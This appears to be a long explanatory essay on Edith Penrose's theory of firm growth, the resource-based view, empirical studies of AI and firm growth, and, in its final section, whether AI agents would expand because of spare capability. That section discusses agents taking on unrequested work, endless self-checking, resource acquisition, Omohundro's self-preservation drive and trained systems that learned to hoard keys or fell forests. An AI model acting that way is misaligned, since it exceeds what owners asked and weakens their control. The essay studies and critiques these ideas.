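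Wernerfelt argued that a resource can bring a firm high returns for a long time when the firm's possession of that resource makes it more expensive, or less rewarding, for others to acquire. For example, a bakery that has supplied the town's cafés for ten years has their loyalty, and a newcomer would have to offer discounts to win them over. He called this a resource position barrier, by analogy with the barriers that keep firms out of a market. A firm needs both kinds, because a market barrier such as the cost of a large oven may keep newcomers out of the bread trade but won't keep out a biscuit maker that already has one.

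Wernerfelt's article still discusses growth. Citing Penrose, he described it as a balance between exploiting existing resources and developing new ones. He also built a small mathematical model to show why a firm might enter markets one at a time. In the model, two products share a process that becomes cheaper with practice.

Suppose the bakery could sell pies in its own shops and frozen pies to supermarkets. In the first year, it would lose £20,000 on the supermarket contract because of wasted pastry. After a year of making pies for its own shops, it would waste less and could earn £10,000 from the same contract. Starting both at once would give the staff more practice and add £5,000 to the second year's profit, but this is less than the £20,000 lost in the first year. In the model, waiting tends to be better when the first market is relatively large, its product gives plenty of practice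 in the shared process, and the second product uses little of that process.

The model keeps Penrose's idea that ordinary work creates new productive services, but it leaves out managers' time and includes no idle resources. The firm enters the second market because practice has made entry profitable, and it would do so even if everyone were already busy.

### Which resources give a lasting advantage?

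Barney, in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (1991), narrowed the question further, to whether a resource could give a firm a lasting advantage. He assumed that firms hold different resources and that these differences last, and he proposed four tests: the resource should be valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute.

The bakery's oven is valuable, but any rival can buy one. Its sourdough might pass all four tests if customers won't accept another bread and nobody, not even the baker, can say exactly why it is so good. A resource can also be hard to imitate because it depends on events that a rival can't repeat, or on relationships among many people.

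Unused managerial time usually fails these tests, because other firms have it too. In the earlier example, pies brought in £110 a day and added £60 to the bakery's costs. If four other bakeries in town also have idle managers, all five may start making pies, and competition may push each bakery's takings from pies down to £65 a day. Pies would still add £5 a day to each bakery's profit, so each has a reason to make them. All five have then grown, but none has an advantage over the others.

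The sourdough can have the opposite effect. If only one baker makes it and she already works full-time, it may keep the bakery more profitable than its rivals for years without freeing any hours for growth. The qualities that make a resource a good source of lasting profit therefore don't necessarily help a firm grow.

*The Future of Resource Based Theory* (Barney et al., 2011) lists the key papers in the field. Its entry for Penrose says she theorised about how resources influence growth, and that "growth is constrained when resources are inadequate". The entry keeps her point that a shortage of resources slows a firm's growth, but leaves out her point that unused resources give the firm a reason to expand. The managerial theorists of the 1960s had done the same.

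### Capabilities inside and outside the firm

The British economist George Richardson took Penrose's ideas in another direction more than a decade before Wernerfelt. In *The Organisation of Industry*, Richardson (1972) used the word "capabilities" for a firm's knowledge, experience and skills. He wanted to explain which activities a firm carries out itself and which it coordinates with other firms. In a later essay, *Some Principles of Economic Organisation*, he summarised his view by describing firms as carrying out activities that suit their capabilities, rather than as making products.

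In his terms, two activities are similar if they draw on the same capabilities, and complementary if they are steps in making the same thing. Langlois gives the example of a rifle, where carving the wooden stock and turning the metal barrel are complementary but need quite different skills. At the bakery, making bread and making pies are similar, while milling flour and baking it are complementary but dissimilar.

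Richardson argued that one firm can direct activities that are both similar and complementary. But complementary activities are usually dissimilar, so different firms carry them out and must coordinate. They can leave coordination to the market, as when a bakery buys whatever flour is on sale, or agree on plans in advance, as when a mill promises to produce a special flour for the bakery's new loaf.

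Penrose had explained why a growing bakery would start making pies rather than shoes. Richardson's distinction also helps explain why the bakery doesn't go on to buy the mill. With it, we can also see another use for spare resources. An idle manager could arrange for a nearby pie maker to supply the bakery's shops, which would occupy the manager and increase the bakery's sales without more ovens or bakers. A researcher who measured growth by the number of employees would miss this increase.

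### Renewing what a firm can do

An advantage that rivals can't copy may still lose its value if customers' tastes or technology change. In 1997, Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen therefore drew attention to what they called dynamic capabilities, a firm's ability to "integrate, build, and reconfigure" its skills when its environment changes quickly (quoted in Langlois). A bakery has this ability if it can learn to make good gluten-free bread when many of its customers give up wheat.

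Penrose had similarly written, in a passage that Kor and Mahoney quote, that even a firm with a revolutionary innovation and a patent must expect rivals to overtake it unless it keeps developing its advantage. But dynamic capabilities matter because a firm's environment changes, whereas Penrose's firm has a reason to try something new even in a stable market, as long as it has unused services.

They also differ about where a firm's knowledge lies. Loasby, in *The Concept of Capabilities*, credits Richardson with setting the agenda for theories of capabilities, but Langlois finds that Richardson had essentially no influence on the strategy researchers who adopted his term "capabilities". Those researchers drew on Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who thought organisations store knowledge in routines, established ways of doing things that continue as staff come and go. A car factory, for instance,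 keeps running and even improving while its workers change.

Penrose thought the most important knowledge belonged to particular people who had worked together. If the bakery's routines instead contain most of the knowledge a new shop needs, recruits can learn by following them, and a shortage of experienced managers limits growth less. Routines help less in deciding what the bakery should try next.

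### The dispute over Penrose's contribution

In 2002, the management scholars Alan Rugman and Alain Verbeke argued that many researchers had misunderstood Penrose's contribution to resource-based theory. Kor and Mahoney report that Rugman and Verbeke thought she offered a theory of optimal growth, said little about how growth affects profits, and had little to add about how firms protect an advantage. In *A Final Word on Edith Penrose* (2004), Rugman and Verbeke argued that she didn't consider rents worth pursuing, and that her real aim was to make society better off through innovation by firms. A rent here means profit beyond what would be enough to keep a resource in its present use.

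Kor and Mahoney replied that Penrose's theory contains five reasons why rivals can't easily copy a firm. The firm's existing resources limit what it can do next, and its managers know things about it that outsiders don't. Those managers have worked together as a team, and some have unusual entrepreneurial vision. Finally, what a firm already knows affects what it can learn and which new businesses suit it.

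Some of the passages they quote support this reply better than others. One is about the shared experience that a firm can't hire from outside, which implies that a rival would gain little by poaching one of the bakery's managers. But the rival's team has its own shared experience, and nothing in the passage suggests that one team is better than the other. Penrose's remark that people and resources together create a firm's "special productive opportunity" has the same limitation, since it shows that firms differ but not that one will earn more.

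The passage on enterprise comes closer to Barney's theory. Penrose thought imagination and a sense of timing were "not likely to be equally available to all firms", which makes them rare. But she went on to say that firms with these qualities have a wider range of investment opportunities, so the benefit she had in mind was room to expand.

Several passages in Penrose count against the claim that she said little about protecting an advantage. The one that best supports Kor and Mahoney is about large manufacturers with a high degree of technical skill in specialised areas. Penrose wrote that this skill, with the market position it brings, is "the strongest and most enduring position a firm can develop". Kor and Mahoney also point to her discussion of brand loyalty, reputation, large capital requirements and favourable arrangements with distributors, all of which protect established firms.

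Rugman and Verbeke are more convincing about Penrose's main question, which was how firms grow. A bakery can open a shop every year while earning only an ordinary return on each one, and so no economic rent. Penrose's theory would explain its growth, but Barney's would not apply, because it covers only firms that do better than their rivals.

Of the three positions, the quotations best support the one Lockett and Thompson (2004) took in *Edith Penrose's Contributions to the Resource-based View*. They accepted that Penrose mainly wanted to explain growth, but argued that her account of how a firm's past shapes its development anticipated many of the later theory's key propositions. Lockett (2005), in *Edith Penrose's legacy to the resource-based view*, added that her work could also help explain the theory's more recent developments.

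Nicolai Foss, in a passage that Langlois quotes, criticised Penrose's followers for forgetting that it is the use, "and not the mere possession, of resources that creates revenue". This is Penrose's distinction between a resource and its services. Someone applying Barney's tests to the sourdough would ask whether a rival could copy it, whereas Penrose would also ask what else the baker could make. Later versions of the theory partly meet Foss's objection. According to *The RBV*, a review of the theory's critics, the theory holds that a firm needs both the right resources and an organisation that can absorb and apply them.

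In 2024, researchers still disagreed about how much the resource-based view took from Penrose. Michie and Oughton wrote that her work led to it, while Langlois judged that it took in surprisingly little of what was new in her book. That year the journal *Strategic Management Review* published a special issue, *Edith Penrose and The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (2024). Its subjects include slack and innovation, patents, multinational companies and "unicorns" (private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars). In their article for the issue, *Edith Penrose's Under-Explored Insights in Strategic Management and International Business Research* (2024), Kor, Mahoney and Danchi Tan review studies of the causes and effects of firm growth and recommend more work on ideas of hers that researchers have neglected.

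### Which resources go with growth?

If growth and lasting profit are different outcomes, different resources should predict them. Nason and Wiklund (2018) tested this in *An Assessment of Resource-Based Theorizing on Firm Growth*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of earlier studies. They used 612 correlations between resources and measures of growth, such as the rise in sales or staff, from 113 studies covering 38,815 firms.

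They classified each resource in two ways. They counted it as passing Barney's tests if it was both valuable and hard to imitate, reasoning that a hard-to-imitate resource is also rare and hard to substitute. They counted it as versatile if a firm could use it for many purposes, a property Penrose had stressed in her 1955 article. Cash, for example, is versatile but easy to imitate. They classed patents as both versatile and hard to imitate, and training in one particular task as not versatile.

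Versatile resources had an average correlation of 0.11 with growth, compared with 0.05 for the others. Whether a resource passed Barney's tests made almost no difference, with averages of 0.09 and 0.08. Nason and Wiklund then put both properties into one regression and repeated it for measures of performance other than growth, using a separate set of 212 correlations from 41 of the studies. The coefficients show how much each property strengthens a resource's link with the outcome:

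| Property of the resource | Growth | Other performance |
|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.05 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Passes Barney's tests | −0.001 (not significant) | 0.09 |

The pattern fits the change of question well. In 1984, Wernerfelt gave a reason to expect part of it when he doubted that versatile resources are more attractive than specialised ones. Versatile resources give a firm more options, he wrote, but it will probably face more competition in using them. The bakeries that all turned to pies faced this kind of competition.

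Nason and Wiklund looked at two of Barney's tests separately. Valuable resources had a stronger link with growth (0.04), and hard-to-imitate resources had a weaker one (−0.03). Nason and Wiklund suggest that what makes a resource hard to copy may also make it hard to move to a new use.

All these effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in growth between firms. After a correction for unpublished results, the correlation for versatile resources fell to 0.067, though it was still statistically significant. The correlations also don't establish whether the resources or the growth came first, since growth may lead a firm to acquire versatile resources.

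Some of the rules for classifying resources are also debatable, although an independent rater agreed with 80% of the decisions about versatility and 82% of those about Barney's tests. Nason and Wiklund counted total assets and total employees as valuable, hard to imitate and not versatile. Both measure a firm's size. If larger firms tend to grow more slowly in percentage terms, including these measures would lower the figures for resources that pass Barney's tests and for those that aren't versatile. Versatile resources would then look better by comparison, even if versatility had no effect. Nason and Wiklund got similar results when they left out several borderline resources, but total assets and total employees weren't among them.

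Even a reliable link between versatility and growth would support only part of Penrose's theory, because a versatile resource may already be fully used. Nason and Wiklund also compared samples by how much the firms spent on research, which they took as a sign of the ability to learn. The correlation between versatile resources and growth was 0.10 in samples of firms that spent relatively heavily and −0.01 in the others. This is some support for Penrose's view that firms find new uses for resources as they learn.

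The evidence on spare resources, or slack, was weaker. The 37 correlations between slack and growth averaged 0.058, which wasn't statistically significant. Versatile resources were no more clearly linked to growth in samples with more slack (0.05) than in those with less (0.03). But this comparison used only nine samples and measured slack by how little firms had borrowed, so it provides almost no information about whether their managers had time to spare.

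## If AI does managers' work, does the limit on growth disappear?

In Penrose's theory, a firm can grow only so fast because its managers have limited time and it can't hire people who already have experience working there. AI might ease both constraints by taking over some of the managers' work and by putting what they have learned into a form that recruits can use. AI here means a resource that a firm pays for and that people still decide how to use.

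### How much of a manager's time can AI free?

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models AI as capital that reduces the time managers spend coordinating their staff. Suppose each worker at the bakery takes up 30% of a manager's time, so one manager can supervise 3.3 workers. Part of that time goes on routine matters such as rotas, which AI can increasingly take over. The rest goes on decisions that AI can't take over. The number of workers a manager can supervise is then:

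*S* = (1 + γ*K*) / (*c* + *f*γ*K*)

Here *K* is the amount of AI capital and γ is how effectively it cuts routine work. The share of a manager's time that each worker takes up at the start is *c*, and *f* is the part of it that AI can't remove. With *c* at 0.3 and γ at 1, the formula gives these figures:

| AI capital (*K*) | Workers per manager if *f* = 0.1 | Workers per manager if *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
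| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 36.7 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 336.7 |

If *f* is 0.1, every worker needs at least a tenth of a manager's time, so a manager can supervise at most ten workers. This limit disappears only if *f* is zero.

Farach is referring to decisions where work could go in very different directions and trying each one first would cost too much. At a newspaper, for example, AI can write up routine news, but the editor must still judge whether to publish a disputed story. Farach cites a benchmark in which AI models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21% when getting it would take substantial further work. The benchmark covered software and research rather than management, and training improved the models' results, so it doesn't show that *f* will stay above zero. Cheap trials could also reduce *f*. If software could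 test a dozen layouts for a new shop in an afternoon, the owner would have less to judge.

Farach assumes a value for *f* rather than measuring it, and holds the number of managers fixed. A firm that can hire or promote more managers can grow past the ceiling, at a cost.

### Does more free time mean faster growth?

Farach's ceiling applies to how many people a given set of managers can supervise, whereas Penrose's limit applies to how fast a firm can expand. The bakery chain from the earlier example shows the difference. With 1,000 shops and 100 managers, it could keep growing by 8% a year if a fifth of the managers not needed to run shops trained recruits. Suppose AI now takes over part of the work of running shops, while opening a shop and training a recruit take as long as before:

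| Running time that AI removes | Managers running shops | Shops opened | Recruits trained | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 8 | 8% |
| Half | 40 | 240 | 24 | 24% |
| Two-thirds | 27 | 293 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 0 | 400 | 40 | 40% |

AI could remove at most two-thirds if *f* were 0.1 and *c* were 0.3. Even in the last row, where *f* is zero, the chain can't grow by more than 40% a year, because somebody still has to open the shops and train the recruits.

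Growth speeds up this much only if the chain keeps its managers. If AI halved the time spent running the chain and the chain dismissed 40 managers, it would have 20 to spare, as before, and could grow by just under 9% a year. A firm still needs a reason to use the freed hours rather than stop paying for them.

Spare AI capacity may give a firm less reason to expand than a spare manager does. The bakery pays a manager's salary even when she is idle, so giving her new work adds little cost. But Baslandze, McClure and colleagues find that firms that adopt AI mostly rent it. If the bakery pays for AI by use, it saves money whenever it leaves the AI idle.

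### Can AI pass on experience?

In the example, each recruit takes up half a year of an experienced manager's time. If recruits could start work at once without training, the chain could hire as many managers as it could pay for. Penrose's limit would be gone, though the chain might still run short of money or customers.

Penrose thought the limit on growth could not disappear because experience could never pass from one person to another. Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, argue that AI may make this transfer possible. They cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-support staff who used an AI assistant. The assistant picked up unwritten habits of the best performers and suggested them to other staff as they worked. Productivity rose by 14% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. Beraja and Talamàs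 also point to software that searches a firm's emails, documents and logs, so that staff can find out how colleagues handled a problem before.

An AI assistant with access to the bakery's messages might warn a new manager that the owner means no when she says "let's think about it." It would help less with getting the bakers to trust him, since they have to work with him first. Customer support is also a favourable case for AI because staff have many similar conversations that software can learn from, whereas a bakery chooses the site of its second shop only once.

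Beraja and Talamàs estimate what faster learning would be worth if AI could provide it. They imagine an economy in which new businesses are as productive from the first day as they would on average become once mature, and in which those that would have failed young never open. Total output would then rise by a factor of:

(*y* × ℓ)<sup>1 − ν</sup>

Here *y* is the size of mature businesses relative to the average, and ℓ is their relative lifespan. The exponent allows for diminishing returns as a business grows, and ν has a conventional value of 0.75. American business sites more than 46 years old are about 2.7 times the average size and have about seven times the average lifespan. These figures give a factor of about 2.1, so output would roughly double. Skipping only the first six years of learning would raise output by nearly 24%.

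Much of this gain has little to do with Penrose's limit. Longer lifespans alone would raise output by about 63%, and the difference in size alone by about 28%. The 28% partly reflects weaker businesses closing rather than learning. The main version of the model lets every business immediately hire as many workers as it wants, so it leaves out the training that slows growth in Penrose's theory.

In this model, faster learning would make the average business smaller. The number of businesses would rise about sevenfold while the total number of workers stayed the same, so the average business would have about a seventh as many workers.

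### Smaller firms or larger ones?

AI could also make it cheaper to buy services from other firms. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that this will shrink many companies. (They founded a company that builds software for this kind of arrangement.) If a bakery uses ten outside services and each must connect separately to every other, there are 45 connections to maintain. A common standard would reduce that to ten. The bakery could then buy its bookkeeping, marketing and delivery planning from specialised AI services and replace any that performed badly.

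Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to shrink in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law and software, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. In fields with more stable knowledge, such as logistics and manufacturing, they expect AI to help managers supervise more people, so firms may grow. The case for smaller firms weakens if somebody has to check each service's work against all the others, since ten services again require 45 comparisons. Their evidence for cheaper connections is so far mostly anecdotal.

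A smaller payroll also doesn't necessarily mean slower growth. A bakery that outsources its deliveries can sell more bread with the same managers, just as a chain can expand faster by franchising.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguish two ways in which AI can improve. More competence means that each worker, human or AI, produces more. Better coordination means that workers lose less by working in a larger group. In their main example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

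1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

With human coordination at 0.75, the best firm size is six workers. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. The formula for the best size doesn't include competence. In Imas and colleagues' wider model, more competent AI can shrink firms, because managers can do more with AI agents. They think current AI systems are still fairly poor at coordinating.

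Penrose also denied that firms have a best size, but for a different reason. She thought managers keep learning how to run larger organisations. Imas and colleagues compare industries that have already adjusted to a given level of AI, so their model doesn't show how long a firm would take to grow from six people to six thousand.

AI might also lead firms into new industries. The bakery's managers would need months to learn the shoe trade, which is why they are more likely to spend their spare time on pies. An AI system that can plan a range of pies can probably plan a range of shoes too, so the bakery's existing knowledge would restrict its choices less. But shoemakers could use the same system. In Farach's model, AI also makes more activities worth coordinating, such as podcasts at a newspaper, but some may go unstaffed if managers can't supervise them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield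 and Koh, 2025) includes the effects of AI agents on firm size and market power among the questions economists have overlooked.

### Have firms that invested in AI grown faster?

The Chicago Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) relates American firms' patents to their later growth. It estimates each patent's value from the rise in the firm's share price when news of the patent came out, and compares firms in the same sector and year, allowing for differences in employment and capital. An AI patent worth about $270,000 was associated with 1.3% more capital, 1% more revenue and 0.8% more employees five years later. For software patents of the same value, the increase in employees was only 0.1%.

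Share prices reflect how much investors expect a firm to grow, so a valuable patent may be a sign of coming growth as well as a cause of it. Patents also identify only the firms that invent AI, not the larger number that use it.

The researchers found no statistically significant effect on whole sectors. The estimates were similar in size to those for firms but much less precise, so it remains unclear whether the growing firms simply took customers from rivals. The researchers attributed the lack of a significant effect to how few firms had adopted AI, about one in 20 by February 2024. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a four-country survey of executives, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69% of businesses reported using it. Later data may therefore give a clearer answer.

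Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used employees' CVs to count the AI specialists at American public companies and compared changes between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation larger rise in the share of AI specialists went with 19.5% more sales and 18.1% more employees. The extra growth began two to three years after the investment. The result held when they used only the differences in hiring that came from firms' earlier links with universities strong in AI.

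The companies grew by creating new products, and their sales per worker didn't change. Penrose described this kind of expansion, but Babina and colleagues attribute it to cheaper product development rather than to managers with spare time.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, find productivity gains in more recent data and trace them to durable, firm-specific knowledge that AI helps to build up. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, gives the main figures. Between 2018 and 2024, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the share of AI workers was associated with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker. Building up such knowledge was part of 58% of AI jobs, compared with 31% of other jobs. This partly supports the idea that AI can preserve what a firm learns. It doesn't show that new managers need less training, because the researchers measured this knowledge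 from job descriptions.

The strongest evidence of cause and effect comes from *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. The researchers told some of the start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, mainly in product development and strategy, and earned 1.9 times the revenue. Their demand for labour didn't change, and they sought 39.5% less outside capital. The largest revenue gains were among the top tenth of firms.

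The start-ups in the control group could presumably have bought the same AI tools. The others' advantage was a better idea of how to use them, which in Penrose's terms is a wider productive opportunity. The experiment suggests that these firms were short of entrepreneurial services, but it leaves open whether they were also short of managers' hours.

Using census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that productivity fell at first when firms adopted AI, which they attribute to the difficulty of adjusting. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster. If adjusting takes up managers' time, adopting AI could slow a firm's expansion before speeding it up.

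### Has anyone measured managers' time?

None of these studies records how managers spend their hours, but *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) measures how many managers firms employ. It found that start-ups built around AI had 25% fewer employees than other start-ups of the same industry and age group, and managers made up a roughly 15% smaller share of their staff. Investors valued the two groups about equally.

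These differences don't show that AI was doing the managers' work. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, start-ups that built AI into their products were smaller, but those whose job advertisements mentioned AI tools more often weren't, once the researchers controlled for other factors. An AI product may need fewer people to deliver it, and so fewer managers to supervise them.

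Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which removed layers of management after adopting AI. That doesn't show whether AI removes the limit on growth either, because the remaining managers might have had more free time or less.

Farach proposes a direct test, which is to measure how much time per worker managers spend reviewing consequential decisions before and after AI takes over routine work. Researchers would have to define those decisions in advance. If the review time per worker stays the same while the routine work disappears, *f* is above zero. Researchers testing Penrose's limit would also need to record how much of experienced managers' time each new manager takes up. In the bakery chain example, training and opening shops still limit growth even when running the shops takes no time.

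## Would an AI system expand because it has capabilities to spare?

In the previous examples, AI helped managers with their work, and people decided what to use it for. An AI agent chooses many of its own next steps, so spare capability might push it to expand, as it does Penrose's managers. This expansion pressure would be a tendency to take on more activity or resources, and it would grow with the agent's unused capability while its assigned goal stayed the same.

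Several authors have compared AI systems with firms, but none appears to have applied Penrose's theory of unused services to AI agents. Doing so extrapolates from her theory, and many of the steps rest on reasoning rather than published evidence.

### What does an agent have to spare?

An AI agent that keeps a bakery's accounts finishes a week's entries in four minutes. The general-purpose model behind it can also write advertisements, compare flour prices and plan a second shop. Like a full-time manager, the model is indivisible because the owner can't buy the bookkeeping ability on its own.

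The model's other abilities are easier to use than a manager's. A manager who negotiates more has to hand over her rotas, but the owner can run a second copy of the model to negotiate while the first does the accounts. The owner also doesn't need a full week of negotiating to make use of the model's ability. Penrose thought firms would grow to make full use of specialised abilities, but that reason mostly disappears if a firm can use such an ability for six minutes at a time.

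Computing power fits her theory less well. The bakery can rent it by the second, and when the agent finishes, the supplier can give the same machines to another customer. Because computing power is so easy to trade, it gives the bakery little reason to expand. If machines stand idle, their owner has a reason to look for more work.

Memory is the closest match to the experience managers gain in Penrose's theory. An agent can learn something lasting from its work only if it keeps information from one task to the next, such as notes on which cafés pay late and which invoices the mill tends to get wrong. After a year it may need fewer steps to do the accounts and be able to judge which cafés should get credit. Its ordinary work has then created new services, as the work of Penrose's assistant manager does, and those services are worth little outside the bakery.

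Unlike her experience, though, the notes are easy to copy. Hadfield and Koh expect firms to duplicate improvements across many agents, and suggest that the obstacles to unlimited growth are intrinsic to humans but not to AI. If they are right, an agent that did expand would face fewer obstacles than a firm does.

An agent's spare capability can also increase overnight, when the developer replaces its model with a better one and its accounts stay the same. Penrose's firms have no equivalent, because managers get better at their jobs gradually.

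### What takes the place of profit?

Penrose's theory depends on people wanting profit and preferring to keep it in the firm. An agent can have a similar motive without having feelings. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out that economists represent firms as agents that maximise profit, and it treats organisations and AI systems as examples of a similar phenomenon. In this sense, an agent has a motive if some aim predicts its choices.

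*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) rejects the analogy with corporations as a basis for giving AI legal personhood, because people ultimately make a corporation's decisions. People also supply the motive to expand in Penrose's firm, whereas an AI agent's motive has to come from its instructions or training.

Suppose the owner tells the agent to earn the bakery as much money as it can. Any unused ability that could bring in more than it costs becomes a reason to do something new, so the bakery may grow even though nobody mentioned growth. The effect could be stronger than in an ordinary firm if the agent also controls the earnings. Unlike the owner, the agent has no mortgage to pay off, so it would buy the delivery van unless the bakery had a better use for the money.

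*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses A-corps, its term for companies that AI agents would control. The agents would depend on the company's resources, which would grow if the agents did well. The argument doesn't require the agents to care about their own survival.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic model of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Existing technology can make them only from certain metals, so other resources go unused. The AI therefore devotes some of what it has to inventing ways to use those other resources, possibly until it can use everything. As in Penrose's theory, unused resources are a reason to innovate, but here the AI doesn't yet hold them.

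An instruction can also have a definite endpoint but leave the means open. Hadfield and Koh quote the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent has no reason to continue once it has the million, but until then it could use almost any of its abilities.

An agent might also expand out of habit, without an explicit objective to do so. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters prefer thorough work, a model may learn to add things nobody requested. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes simpler systems that learned such habits. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where there were many, then cut down whole forests in new surroundings.

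A habit of doing extra work counts as pressure to expand only if the extra work grows with spare capability. Suppose an agent that prepares accounts may take up to 100 steps, each a command and its result, and needs 20 for the accounts. If it has learned to use all its steps, it fills the other 80 with extra work, and a better model that needs only 10 would fill 90. An agent that always adds one suggestion at the end would still add only one if it became more capable, so its habit would not count.

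Thorstad doubts that language models will misunderstand their goals as badly as the key collector did, because their training covers much more. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do over hundreds of steps with real tools. His argument also concerns catastrophic failures. He accepts that milder ones may escape notice, and a habit of doing slightly too much would be among them.

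Agents can also err in the opposite direction, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

### When is a finished task finished?

Keeping last week's accounts is a bounded task, since at some point they are complete and correct. An agent with spare capability could still use it to check the accounts after that point, because it can't be completely certain that they are correct.

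Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discussed an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, such an AI would always gain more from becoming more certain that it had made ten than from stopping.

Whether the agent ever stops checking its work depends on what a check costs. Suppose correct accounts are worth £100 to the owner and incorrect ones are worth nothing. The agent is 99% sure it has them right, and each check finds and corrects half of whatever errors remain. The first check reduces the chance of an error from 1% to 0.5%, which is worth 50p. The next is worth 25p, then 12.5p, then 6.25p. If a check costs 10p, or 0.1% of the task's value, the agent stops after three.

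| Price of a check | Checks made | Remaining chance of an error | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0 | 1% | £0 |
| 10p | 3 | 0.125% | 30p |
| 1p | 6 | 0.016% | 6p |
| 0.1p | 9 | 0.002% | 0.9p |
| Free | No limit | Ever closer to zero | £0 |

Idle capability matters here because it reduces the resources each check uses, just as idle managers make pies cheaper to produce. The effect is small as long as each check uses some resources. A tenfold reduction adds only three or four checks, and the total resources used for checking fall. The agent would always have a reason to continue only if checks used no resources.

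Most checks have some drawback in practice. A check might introduce a mistake, for example by "correcting" an entry that was right. If the chance of that is 0.01%, the agent should stop after six checks even if checking uses no resources. Repeated checks by the same model are also likely to miss the same errors, so later ones may be much less useful than the example assumes. A deadline also gives the agent a reason to stop if nobody can correct the accounts after it.

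But the price has to be part of the agent's objective. The owner may pay 10p for every check, but if she has told the agent only to get the accounts right, the 10p gives it no reason to stop. She is then like shareholders whose managers spend the firm's money freely. She could tell the agent what a check costs and what correct accounts are worth to her, which would remove its reason to continue after the third check. A fixed allowance is a cruder solution, because an agent with 20 free checks would make all 20.

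Endless checking is also a narrow kind of expansion, because this agent does more of the same job, while Penrose's managers move from bread to pies. The agent's task is bounded, so it has no reason to plan a second shop. It might branch out a little if it ran out of ways to check the books with the records it had, perhaps by writing to the mill about an invoice or asking the owner for access to more records.

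### How does this differ from seeking resources?

Many researchers expect AI agents to seek resources for another reason, which they call instrumental convergence. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might all seek them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He listed four tendencies that he expected in almost any goal-directed AI: to use resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources and find new ways to reach its goal. He thought these tendencies would operate unless the AI's goals explicitly opposed them.

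Omohundro also described American corporations as analogues of such systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that the same tendencies apply to companies, committees and even bacteria. But he argues from the usefulness of resources for a goal, whereas Penrose argues from resources that a firm already has and doesn't fully use.

The two are most similar on efficiency. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible. It would seek money for chess books and tutors, and it would also improve its search method, which takes work once but helps in every later game. Because its goal is open-ended, the robot can use everything it saves. In a bounded task, greater efficiency only adds to the surplus. If the accounts agent cuts its work from four minutes to two, it has two more spare minutes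 but no additional accounts to keep.

Critics of instrumental convergence have focused on the inference from what would help an agent to what it will do. According to Thorstad, Bostrom makes this inference when he moves from the claim that some things are useful for many goals to the claim that intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing resources can itself interfere with an agent's goal. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

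Part of Gallow's objection doesn't apply to Penrose's argument, because the accounts agent can already negotiate and doesn't have to use resources to acquire that ability. Using the ability still takes time and computing. Thorstad's point applies in full, because the agent may also have learned to stay within what the owner asked for.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. As Thorstad explains, they treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and aim to show that for most goals, in a certain sense, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Gallow, who assumes that an agent's desires are random, also finds a bias towards actions that leave it more choices later, but no bias towards acquiring resources.

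Keeping options open can mean leaving resources unused. An agent managing £5,000 of a bakery's money keeps more options open by leaving it in the bank than by buying a pie oven. Penrose's argument, by contrast, is about why one would spend the money.

The two arguments also differ about which agents should expand. Suppose two agents each have an hour of computing a day, and one needs four minutes of it while the other could use two hours. Instrumental convergence gives the agent that is short of computing a stronger reason to seek more. If Penrose's argument carries over to AI, the agent with time to spare should take on more work. Spare capability alone would not easily explain why an agent with 56 idle minutes tried to get more computing.

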